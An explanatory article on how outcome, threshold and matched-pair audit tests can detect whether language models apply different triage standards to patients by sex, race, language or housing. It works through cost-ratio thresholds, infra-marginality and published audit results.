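# Outcome and threshold tests for discrimination in triage decisions by language models

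## What are a risk estimate and a decision threshold in triage?

Outcome tests and threshold tests are statistical methods for checking whether a decision maker holds different groups of people to different standards. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for bank loans, and researchers have since used it on police searches and scientific publishing. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) later introduced the threshold test. Both methods assume that the decision maker estimates how likely some event is and acts if the estimate is high enough. Medical triage fits that description well, and language models now give triage advice directly to the public.

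### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

Triage is the rapid sorting of patients who arrive for emergency care, so that staff see those in more immediate need first. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, and 94% of the departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) for triage. The ESI runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent).

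A nurse assigns the level by working through four decision points in order. If the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as assisted ventilation or defibrillation, the level is 1. If not, the nurse considers whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused, and whether the pain or distress is severe. Any of these makes it level 2. For the remaining patients, who are stable, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the visit will take, counting laboratory tests as one kind, imaging as another, and so on. Patients who need two or more kinds are level 3, those who need one kind are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs. An adult heart rate above 100 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider a more urgent level.

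The ESI sorts patients mainly by severity, meaning how unstable they are now and how likely they are to get worse soon. Prognosis is a separate criterion, meaning how a patient will fare in the end, such as the chance of surviving with treatment. A patient with a severe allergic reaction belongs in level 1 even though the hospital may well send them home afterwards, and the Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses that the likelihood of discharge has no bearing on that level. A hospital that ranked by prognosis could place a very sick patient with little chance of recovery behind a less sick one who would benefit more.

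The role of probability is clearest at level 2, where the nurse has to decide whether the patient is likely to deteriorate. The scale puts no number on "likely", and research cited in the handbook found nurses accurate at this point only about 43% of the time. Two nurses can disagree because one thinks deterioration is more probable, or because they agree on the probability but one is less willing to take the chance.

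### The threshold rule

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to triage by language models. It re-examines a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released in early 2026, sent fewer than half of the clear emergencies to an emergency department. Such a failure can come from the model's risk estimate, the probability it assigns to the event that justifies acting (here, that the patient needs emergency care). It can also come from the decision threshold, the risk estimate above which the model recommends referral. Better medical knowledge would correct a bad estimate but not a badly placed threshold.

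Where the threshold belongs follows from a short calculation. Reduce the choice to referring the patient or not, and let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Referral is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an unnecessary referral. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p times the cost of a missed emergency. Referral is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

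p ≥ t, where t = cost of an unnecessary referral / (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency).

The threshold t depends only on the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary referral. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves t unchanged. At a cost ratio of 9:1, t is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 4:1, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A clinic that uses 9:1 therefore refers a patient whose risk is 15%, and a clinic that uses 4:1 does not, even though they agree about the patient's condition.

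*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has a worked example with a 4:1 loss ratio, where a miss has a loss of 80 and a false alarm a loss of 20. At p = 0.30, the expected loss is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so acting is better. At p = 0.20, both are 16, so 0.20 is the threshold. At p = 0.10, the expected loss is 18 for acting and 8 for holding back, so holding back is better.

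The idea is old in medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds, because a physician can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. When no further test is available, there is only one threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives as 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If B is the harm from a missed emergency and H is the harm from an unnecessary referral, this is the formula above.

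In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive a more general version of the rule, with separate terms for the benefits of correct decisions. They point out that a single threshold can fail when costs differ from person to person, when the decision maker is averse to risk, when resources run short, or when a decision about one person affects others. Emergency departments often run short of resources. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the probability and the costs must be independent of each other. They are concerned with conditions such as a recurrent blood clot, where treatment is meant to prevent the same event that defines the disease, so the calculation counts that event twice. For triage, this favours an event like "needs emergency care now" over "will die this week", because referral changes the chance of dying.

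Even "needs emergency care" can be defined in more than one way, and a 10% threshold means something quite different under each definition. Yamin and colleagues counted 64 emergencies among 576 case variants when they included only cases where physicians were unambiguous that the patient belonged in the emergency department at once. In an expanded set of 1,248 variants, they counted 640 under a definition that also included urgent cases on which the physicians were unsure.

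There is no single correct cost ratio. Stroke and sepsis protocols are designed to accept false alarms, and a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably use different ratios. A language model that recommends referral for some patients and not others behaves as if it had a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. Yamin and colleagues estimate this ratio by comparing the model's decisions with its stated probabilities.

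When a model doesn't state probabilities, it is hard to separate its risk estimates from its decision threshold. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave 39,375 real cases from a Greek hospital to seven language models from 2025 and compared the results with the physicians' decisions. Qwen 3 predicted admission for about 79% of the patients whom physicians admitted and about 43% of those they did not. ChatGPT-5 Instant predicted it for under 25% of the admitted patients and about 15% of the rest. A higher threshold would lower both rates in this way, but ChatGPT-5 Instant also hardly distinguished between the two groups, and changing its threshold would not fix that.

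### Where a group difference can arise

If a model refers a larger share of one group of patients than of another, the groups may differ in risk, the model may misjudge the risk of one group, or it may apply a different threshold to each group.

A model may refer one group more often than another because their risks really differ. Heart attacks are more common among older people with chest pain than among younger ones, so a larger share of the older patients have a risk above 10%, and a model with accurate estimates and a single 10% threshold refers more of them. The two groups have different risk distributions, meaning that risk is spread differently across their patients. If the model takes age into account, it practices what economists call statistical discrimination, which is using group membership to improve a risk estimate while applying one threshold to everybody. Car insurers do the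 same when they charge young men more. The term doesn't imply that the practice is acceptable or unacceptable. American law, for instance, bars police officers from using race to decide on a search except in narrow circumstances, even if using it would make searches more efficient.

A model can also misjudge the risk itself. A woman with a heart attack may have nausea and fatigue, and a model that has learned mostly from men with crushing chest pain may put her risk at 6% when 14% of patients like her are emergencies. With the threshold at 10% for everyone, she stays at home. The usual check for this kind of error is calibration within groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines this to mean that, among the people in each group who receive a given probability, about that fraction should be positive cases. For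 example, about one in ten of the women whom a model puts at 10% should need emergency care, and the same should be true of the men.

Leaving group membership out of the estimate can cause the error. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It does not take sex into account. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. The score overstated the women's risk, and a judge who applied one cut-off to everybody would have detained some women who were less dangerous than men who went free. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model that gave every patient with a headache the average risk for headaches could be calibrated in both groups and still miss a patient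 with a brain haemorrhage.

The remaining possibility is a double standard, which means different thresholds for different groups at the same risk. Suppose a model estimates a 15% risk of an emergency for two patients but refers only the one who speaks English, because its threshold is 10% for English speakers and 20% for patients who need an interpreter. These thresholds imply that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a wasted visit for English speakers but only four times as bad for the others. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, though they sometimes use the term more broadly. Becker also applied it to decision makers who treat a group worse because they are ignorant of its true merits. Corbett-Davies and Goel follow him in applying it to the COMPAS example, where the threshold is the same for both sexes and the estimate is at fault.

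### What referral rates can and cannot show

The simplest test for discrimination, the benchmark test, compares how often each group receives the decision. Much of the evidence on human triage takes this form. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments and found that Black and Hispanic patients tended to receive less acute ESI scores than White patients. Physicians then evaluated them more intensely than White patients with the same chief symptoms. This casts some doubt on the idea that they were simply less ill, although the intensity of an evaluation is also a person's decision and not a measurement of risk.

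In a made-up example, groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and a model refers 30% of A and 20% of B. The conditions in any of the last three rows of the table would produce B's 20% rate, so the rates alone cannot show whether the model discriminates.

| Group | True risks | Risk estimates | Threshold | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 patients at 5%, 100 at 15%, 200 at 40% | Correct | 10% | 300 |
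| B, lower true risk | 800 at 5%, 100 at 15%, 100 at 40% | Correct | 10% | 200 |
| B, misjudged risk | Same as A | 7% for the patients whose true risk is 15% | 10% | 200 |
| B, double standard | Same as A | Correct | 20% | 200 |

If B's true risk is lower, every patient in B receives the same decision as an equally ill patient in A. If the model misjudges the risk or applies a double standard, 100 patients in B with a 15% risk stay at home while patients in A with the same risk go to hospital. About 15 of those 100 patients in B have an emergency. The two referral rates alone are not enough to distinguish these situations.

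Two groups can also have equal referral rates when their thresholds differ. Suppose B is the sicker group, with 600 patients at 5% risk, 100 at 15% and 300 at 40%, and its threshold is 20%. The model now refers 300 patients from each group, despite the different thresholds. When rates differ, the group with the higher rate may face either the lower or the higher threshold. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which police search 71% of one group of drivers and 64% of another. These rates can arise when the first group faces the lower threshold (30% against 35%) or, with a different spread of risk, when it faces the higher one (30% against 25%).

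The natural remedy is to compare patients who are equally ill. Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015), in *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, tried to do this with records from 22 emergency departments of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, adjusting for heart rate, breathing rate, pain level, age and the nurse's experience, among other things. Black patients still received less urgent scores than White patients, and the gap was wider among men. The adjustment makes a difference in true risk a less likely explanation, but it can account only for what was recorded. A nurse also sees grey skin and sweat and hears how a patient breathes between words. If such signs are more common in one group and nobody writes them down, a gap can remain after adjustment even if nurses treated equally ill patients equally, or the adjustment can hide unequal treatment. Statisticians call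 this omitted-variable bias, and Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, regard it as typical of such studies.

Adding more controls creates the opposite problem, because a control can absorb the effect of an unjustified rule. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement shut out most Black employees and had little to do with the work. An analyst who controlled for diplomas would have found a smaller racial gap. Recorded pain could cause the same problem in triage. If staff record lower pain scores for one group, adjusting for pain removes some of the difference under study. In data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, Jung and colleagues found much wider racial gaps in searches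 for weapons when they controlled only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon than when they controlled for every available variable.

This is less of a problem with language models. A model that reads a written case can't use a sign such as grey skin unless somebody has described it, so an investigator with the full text has all the information about the patient that the model had. In the Greek study, that information was age, symptoms, and whatever vital signs and level of consciousness the staff had documented. Nedos and colleagues still could not compare ethnic groups, because the hospital did not record ethnicity.

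## What do audits that change only the patient's demographic details show?

An investigator can compare how a language model triages equally ill patients by giving it a matched pair, which is two versions of one case description that differ only in a demographic detail, such as "59-year-old female" and "59-year-old male". Economists test employers in a similar way by sending out identical résumés under different names.

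The investigator excludes cases in which changing the demographic detail would make no sense, such as changing the sex of a pregnant patient, then gives the model both versions of each remaining case separately, with the same instructions. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. The direction of the flips also matters, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose changing the sex alters the triage level in 12 of 100 pairs. If the woman is rated less urgent in six pairs and the man in the other six, neither sex is worse off on average. If the woman is rated less urgent in eight and the man in four, the net effect is four percentage points against women.

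A model's answer can flip even when the prompt is unchanged, including at settings that are supposed to remove randomness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test by Bellibatlu and colleagues that reran unchanged clinical prompts on six models. Between 2.5% and 23.7% of the repeated answers differed, depending on the model. A flip rate below this noise floor is not evidence of bias.

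The audit measures the total effect of a demographic label on the model's decision. Let D(x, g) be the probability that the model refers the patient in case x when the description carries the label g. The total effect is the average of D(x, woman) − D(x, man) over the cases. Since nothing else in the description changes, only the label can explain a difference. The effect is "total" because it includes every route by which the label can change the answer. For example, the model might infer a race, an age or an income from a name, and any of these might change its risk estimate or its decision threshold.

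### Sex and race

In an early test, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (2023) added "White" or "Black" to 45 short cases and scored GPT-4's diagnoses and triage advice again. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that the added information did not affect performance, but they consider the sample too small to generalise from. An effect that changes 2% of decisions would change about one case in 45.

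Lee and colleagues used 190 real patients from a Boston hospital and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B) assigned each version an ESI level, where 1 is the most urgent. GPT-4o mini's widest gap was between Native Hawaiian women, who averaged 2.38, and White men, who averaged 3.05. Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as more urgent than men overall (2.68 against 2.95), as did GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku by smaller margins. The other four models showed no significant overall difference between the sexes.

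Race had a statistically significant effect in five of the seven models, but some of these effects were small. Llama 3.1 70B's averages for men ranged only from 2.46 to 2.52 across the racial groups, equivalent to moving about six patients in a hundred by one level. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex, race or the combination of the two. These results contradict the paper's claim that every model was significantly biased. The paper also calls White men the least preferred group in all models, but they have the lowest priority only in Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and, tied with Asian men, Claude 3 Sonnet.

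These preferences are mostly the opposite of the pattern in human triage, where Joseph and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic patients received less acute scores. In data cited by *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), human staff were 41% more likely to underestimate the urgency of a Black man's condition than a White woman's. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training has made some models overcompensate, but they did not test this.

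A larger audit found that some models disadvantaged women. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 pairs from the records of the same Boston hospital. Each description contained the patient's age, complaint, vital signs, history and medications, along with an invented first name. The name changed with the sex but remained typical of the patient's race. The table gives the results for five models. A flip is "against women" if the female version received the less urgent level.

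| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed | Flips against women per flip against men | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points against women |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points against women |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points against women |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.5 points against men |
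| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 1.8 points against men |

The net effects follow from the published flip rates and ratios. If w is the share of pairs that flip against women and m the share that flip against men, the flip rate is f = w + m and the ratio is r = w/m, which gives

w − m = f(r − 1)/(r + 1).

For DeepSeek V3.1 this is 12.0 × 1.15/3.15, or 4.4 points. The ratios for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2 are statistically compatible with no difference between the sexes.

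Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance, and all five models exceeded that level. The column with the details removed suggests that 5% was too low for some of them. Those descriptions had no name, age or sex, and "they" replaced "he" and "she". The two versions of a pair should then be identical, except for any gendered words left in the clinical details, so most of the remaining flips are probably noise. For DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3 Super, flips were about as common as in the original pairs, or more common. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini 3 Flash, by submitting 500 descriptions twice. The answers differed in two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%).

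DeepSeek V3.1's flip rate is therefore weak evidence of an effect of sex, but the direction of its flips is much stronger evidence. Noise should affect women and men equally, yet the model's flips went against women about twice as often as against men. When the name, age and sex were removed, that ratio was 1.00. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Gemini 3 Flash's imbalance was also greatest for chest pain, at 4.83 to 1.

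Using more than 150,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that identical patients received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when described as female. Young and Matthews call their own effects much larger, but they are comparing ratios of flips with a difference in how often patients received a less severe score. If the 2.1% is a difference in percentage points, it lies between the net effects for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

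The effect of a patient's sex also depends on how the description conveys it. When Young and Matthews changed only the word for the sex and the pronouns, DeepSeek V3.1's ratio was 1.57. When they changed only the name, keeping the sex and race the same, it was 1.02. For Gemini 3 Flash, changing the sex alone produced no imbalance (1.00), and the disadvantage to women appeared only when the name changed too. That comparison is less certain because the separate tests of Gemini 3 Flash ran on a different online service from the main audit.

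Changes to the instructions had inconsistent effects. Telling the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini 3 Flash's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but barely changed DeepSeek V3.1's, and it raised GPT-4.1 Nano's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%. Lee and colleagues found smaller demographic differences when they asked models to reason step by step. In the larger audit, the same request made all five models agree less with the nurses' levels, and Gemini 3 Flash put 93% of patients in level 1. An audit result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, so a hospital that changes the prompt needs a new audit.

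### Language, housing and other circumstances

The largest audit, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, nine models received 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, with 32 patient backgrounds each, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* describes the changes in triage priority, tests and treatment as occasional. Recommendations for mental health assessments, a separate decision from triage, changed far more. For some patients, the models recommended these assessments at least six times as often as was clinically indicated.

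Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The models were MedLLaMA2 and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's MedGemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The main test used 352 emergency visits by children. Each model assigned an ESI level to the description of each visit, first alone and then with one fact added, such as the child's race, insurance or housing. The researchers instructed the models to disregard such facts.

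Before testing for bias, Aljohani and colleagues ran every unchanged case five times. One version of MedGemma gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, so they excluded it. GPT-OSS-120B was perfectly consistent, but adding a race or language changed its answer 53% of the time. The same additions changed 19% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and fewer than 5% of the answers from a version that the researchers had trained further on triage cases. That version still responded when they added that the child was having a seizure, choosing a more urgent level every time.

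Many of these changes don't show that a model treats groups differently, because the original description contained no label. Adding that the child spoke English changed 19% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and adding that an interpreter was needed changed 26%. Measuring the effect of language requires comparing the two additions. With "English", 14% of the answers became less urgent and 5% more urgent. With an interpreter, 9% became less urgent and 17% more urgent. The model therefore tended to give priority to children who needed an interpreter. The labels "White" and "Black" had nearly the same effect as each other. With each label, slightly more answers became less urgent than more urgent, by 1.7 and 2.0 percentage points respectively.

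Housing had a larger effect. "Stable housing" made 18% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers less urgent and almost none more urgent, while homelessness made 16% more urgent and under 3% less urgent. Aljohani and colleagues regard race, language, insurance, income and housing as irrelevant to the ESI level unless they change the clinical picture. They treat concerns about safety at home, a recent hospital stay and an ambulance crew's advance warning differently, because each may carry medical information. Safety concerns made 33% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers more urgent, which may be sensible. The version with extra training rated about 11% of children as less urgent when told they had arrived during a busy night or weekend, which is harder to defend.

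*Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026) links such changes to patients' outcomes. As Young and Matthews summarise it, the study found harmful changes in priority from psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use, but none from race, language or insurance. Homelessness appears harmful in that study but gave children a higher priority in Qwen2.5-7B, so the direction of an effect in one model and group of patients can't be assumed for another.

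### Null results and newer models

Young and Matthews found almost no demographic differences in their pain-management audit of November 2026. The main part covered 17 models, several of them tested in more than one setting, such as with extended reasoning on or off. Each model rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The patients were women and men of four racial groups, and the description either stated their identity or only implied it through a name. The researchers compared each patient with a White man in the same case, making 1,386 comparisons in total. About 69 of these would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and none was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With a less strict correction within each model, a few differences remained, and these favoured Black patients.

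A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the audit was too small to find one. Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence, which requires the range of plausible differences to lie within a chosen margin around zero. All the differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of the 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that identity hardly affected the ratings. The evidence on opioids is weaker, since the first part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. It could easily have missed an effect as large as DeepSeek V3.1's 4.4 points in triage. Differences between models were far larger than any between patients, and the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on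 the model.

A different group, led by Young, had earlier given 40 real pain cases to GPT-4 and Gemini and also found no influence of race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran tested triage itself in a preregistered audit, meaning that they fixed their comparisons before seeing the results. They changed only the names of job applicants, loan applicants and patients awaiting triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Having the model rank people together instead of rating them one at a time mattered about as much as changing the names.

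The positive triage results come largely from older or smaller models. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the nine models in Omar and colleagues' audit all date from before April 2025. The most recent models in the sex audit were Gemini 3 Flash and Nemotron 3 Super. The pain audit included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026, but it did not test triage. DeepSeek's newer model showed no detectable bias in judging pain, but it may still rate women with chest pain as less urgent. None of these audits includes the largest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

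### What a changed decision leaves open

Suppose a model refers a 50-year-old man with chest pain but not a woman whose description is otherwise identical. It may use a 10% risk threshold for both and estimate the risk at 12% for him and 8% for her. Or it may estimate 12% for both but require 15% before it refers a woman. Only the second is a double standard, but the audit records the same difference in referrals in both cases. To tell which explanation applies to a given pair, an investigator needs the model's risk estimate for each version as well as its decisions.

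A lower risk estimate for the woman could be accurate, because heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age, at least in middle age. DeepSeek V3.1's flips against women with chest pain might therefore reflect a real difference in risk, an exaggerated one, or a stricter threshold. Lee and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that identical symptoms should always lead to the same ESI level. They point out that the ESI has no separate rules for sex or race, but concede that sex, in particular, can sometimes justify a different decision. Under their assumption, any consistent effect of the label counts as bias, but somebody who wants triage to follow the best available risk estimate would accept some of these effects.

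The absence of flips is also ambiguous, because two faults in a model can cancel out. A model could underestimate a woman's risk, at 8% instead of 12%, but also use a lower threshold of 7% for women, so that it refers both versions of the patient. Flips also depend on which cases the investigator chooses. If the threshold is 10% for men and 20% for women, cases with risks below 5% or above 40% will produce no flips, while cases with risks around 15% will produce many. Young and Matthews balanced their sample across ESI levels, so 17% of it was at level 1, compared with 6% of the hospital's patients. Their flip rates therefore don't estimate how often the models would treat patients differently in that hospital.

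A matched pair can also miss errors that arise from symptoms rather than demographic labels. A model that underestimates the risk behind nausea and fatigue in both sexes gives the same answer for both versions and passes the audit. If women with heart attacks have these symptoms more often than men do, the model will still miss a larger share of the women's heart attacks. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* showed, according to Young and Matthews, that clinical text can trigger biased triage even without explicit demographic identifiers. Changing only the demographic details does not measure the effect of this text.

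The audit also cannot show which of two different answers is correct. Hospital records may show whether the real patient needed emergency care, but the patient in the altered version never existed, so there is no outcome to check.

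## What does the outcome test compare, and why can it mislead?

The outcome test uses only real patients. An analyst finds what share of the patients referred by a model turned out to need emergency care, and compares this share, the success rate, between groups. The records need to contain only each patient's group, the model's decision, and the outcome for those it referred. The analyst doesn't have to adjust for symptoms, which avoids the benchmark test's difficulty with unrecorded signs. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) counts the outcome test among the most popular methods for detecting discrimination. It is especially prominent in criminal justice.

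### Becker's argument

In his 1957 book on discrimination, Becker treated prejudice as a taste that costs money. An employer who dislikes a group gives up profit to avoid hiring its members, and the lost profit measures the discrimination. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, applied the same reasoning to mortgages. Studies at the time compared applicants with similar incomes and credit histories and typically found that banks rejected Black applicants too often, but not Asian American ones. Becker thought the studies should instead have checked whether banks' loans to minorities were more profitable than their loans to White borrowers. A bank that discriminates accepts White applicants who are barely profitable and turns down similar Black applicants. Its Black borrowers then include fewer weak cases, so it should earn more on their loans.

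In triage, referral corresponds to the loan and needing emergency care to repayment. Suppose a model refers men whose risk is at least 10% but women only if their risk is at least 20%. The women it refers include nobody with a risk between 10% and 20%, so, other things being equal, a larger share of them than of the referred men will need emergency care. A higher success rate is therefore a sign that a group faces a higher threshold.

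Whether a higher threshold is a disadvantage depends on whether the decision is a benefit or a burden. Referral benefits somebody who may be having a heart attack, so a higher success rate for one group suggests discrimination against it. A police search is a burden, so a lower success rate suggests discrimination. Officers who search Black drivers on weaker suspicion apply a lower threshold to them and find contraband less often. Medical decisions can also be burdens. If a model sends homeless patients for mental health assessments they don't need, the success rate of those assessments will be low.

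### The average and the threshold

The difficulty is that the success rate is an average. Let R be a patient's true risk given everything the model knows about the patient, and let t_g be the threshold for group g. If the model refers everybody with R ≥ t_g, then

success rate of group g = E[R | R ≥ t_g, G = g],

which is the mean risk of the patients in group g who are at or above the threshold. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, give the same formula for police searches. The quantity of interest is t_g, but the test compares these means, which also depend on how risk is spread above t_g.

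In the earlier example of referral rates, the model refers 300 patients from group A. Of these, 100 have a 15% risk of an emergency and 200 have a 40% risk, so we expect 15 + 80 = 95 to have one. The table gives the same calculation for each version of group B.

| Group | Threshold | Referred | Expected emergencies among them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 300 | 95 | 32% |
| B, lower true risk | 10% | 200 | 55 | 28% |
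| B, misjudged risk | 10% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| B, double standard | 20% | 200 | 80 | 40% |

Under the double standard, B's success rate is 40% against A's 32%, so the test correctly suggests that B faces a higher threshold. The test gives a false alarm when B has a lower true risk but both groups face the same 10% threshold. B has only 100 patients at 40% risk, while A has 200, so B's success rate is lower and an analyst would conclude that the model favours B.

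This is the problem of infra-marginality. Average outcomes reflect patients far above the threshold as well as those at it, so they can differ between groups even when the thresholds are equal. Becker's reasoning concerned applicants whom a bank only just accepts, but the test averages over everybody it accepts. *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres, 2002) applies this distinction to police searches. A lower average success rate in searches of minorities doesn't prove that officers accepted a lower chance of success in the searches they only just decided to make. Simoiu and colleagues credit Ayres with the first detailed discussion, though they find signs that lending researchers knew of the problem by 1993.

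The two 40% rows in the table show a separate limitation. Misjudging B's risk leads to the same referrals and outcomes as judging it correctly and applying a 20% threshold. Gaebler and Goel therefore define discrimination by the threshold on true risk, so a consistent underestimate counts as an unintended double standard. Ayres describes a common cause of such misjudgments, which he calls the problem of subgroup validity. A characteristic may predict the outcome in one group but not in another. For example, a model that relies on crushing chest pain to predict risk for both sexes could produce different success rates for men and women without using sex as an input.

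### Examples in which the test points the wrong way

The outcome test can also miss a double standard, get its direction wrong, or indicate one where none exists. Suppose that half the patients in group A have a 5% risk and half have a 75% risk, while half the patients in group B have a 5% risk and half have a 50% risk. The model refers everyone whose risk is above 10%, which is the higher-risk half of each group. The success rates among referred patients are then 75% for A and 50% for B. B's lower rate makes its threshold look lower under the outcome test, although the model applies the same threshold to both groups.

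If B's threshold is raised to 40%, the model still refers the same people, because B's patients are all either well below the threshold or above it. The referral rate stays at 50% for both groups, and the success rates stay at 75% for A and 50% for B. B's threshold is now four times A's, and the model's cost ratio is 9:1 for A but only 1.5:1 for B, yet the test still suggests that B is the favoured group. Any threshold for B above 5% and up to 50% would produce the same rates.

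The higher threshold harms nobody in this example, because no patient in B has a risk between 10% and 40%, but it would harm a patient with a 30% risk. The problem doesn't depend on such gaps. In the drivers' example by Simoiu and colleagues, risk varies continuously and the search rates are 71% and 64%. Searches find contraband on 39% of the searched drivers in the first group and 44% in the second, whether the thresholds are 30% and 35% or 30% and 25%.

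Only the second group's risk distribution has to change much between these two versions. In both, it is a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. In the first version, parameters of 10.3 and 16.2 give a mean risk of 39% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. In the second, parameters of 2.1 and 4.1 give a mean of 34% and a standard deviation of 18 points. The wider spread puts more drivers far above the threshold, which raises the success rate, and more far below it, which keeps the search rate down even though the threshold is lower. The benchmark and outcome tests both suggest discrimination against the first group, but in the second version they are wrong.

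Simoiu and colleagues consider the second version quite ordinary. A wide spread means that officers can easily tell the innocent from the guilty. If innocent members of a minority expect the police to treat them badly, they may look as nervous as somebody with drugs in the car, and the group's estimated risks will bunch together in the middle. Something similar could happen in triage if men with heart attacks had more recognisable symptoms than women. The model might estimate the risk at either 3% or 60% for most men and at around 20% for most women. With a 10% threshold for both, its referrals of men would have a much higher success rate, and the test would suggest that men faced a higher threshold.

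Simoiu and colleagues found signs of this problem in 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In 42 of the departments, the benchmark and outcome tests gave conflicting results about whether officers discriminated against Black or White drivers. In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the White drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of White drivers. Because searches of White drivers found contraband less often, the outcome test alone would indicate discrimination against White drivers.

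A likely explanation is that searches prompted by the sight of suspected contraband were three times as frequent per stop for Black drivers in Raleigh. These searches succeed 52% of the time, so they can raise the average success rate without showing how officers treat doubtful cases. Simoiu and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure which test better describes Raleigh's police. Their own threshold test, which estimates thresholds and risk distributions together, suggests discrimination against Black drivers.

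### Can more data or a second test help?

Adjusting for more information about the patients does not solve the problem. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, discuss a mortgage study in which Berkovec and colleagues found no evidence of prejudice in default rates. Ross had objected that omitted variables bias this kind of analysis too, but in the opposite direction from a comparison of rejection rates. If Black applicants have weaker finances in ways the researcher can't see, comparing rejection rates exaggerates discrimination, while comparing default rates hides it.

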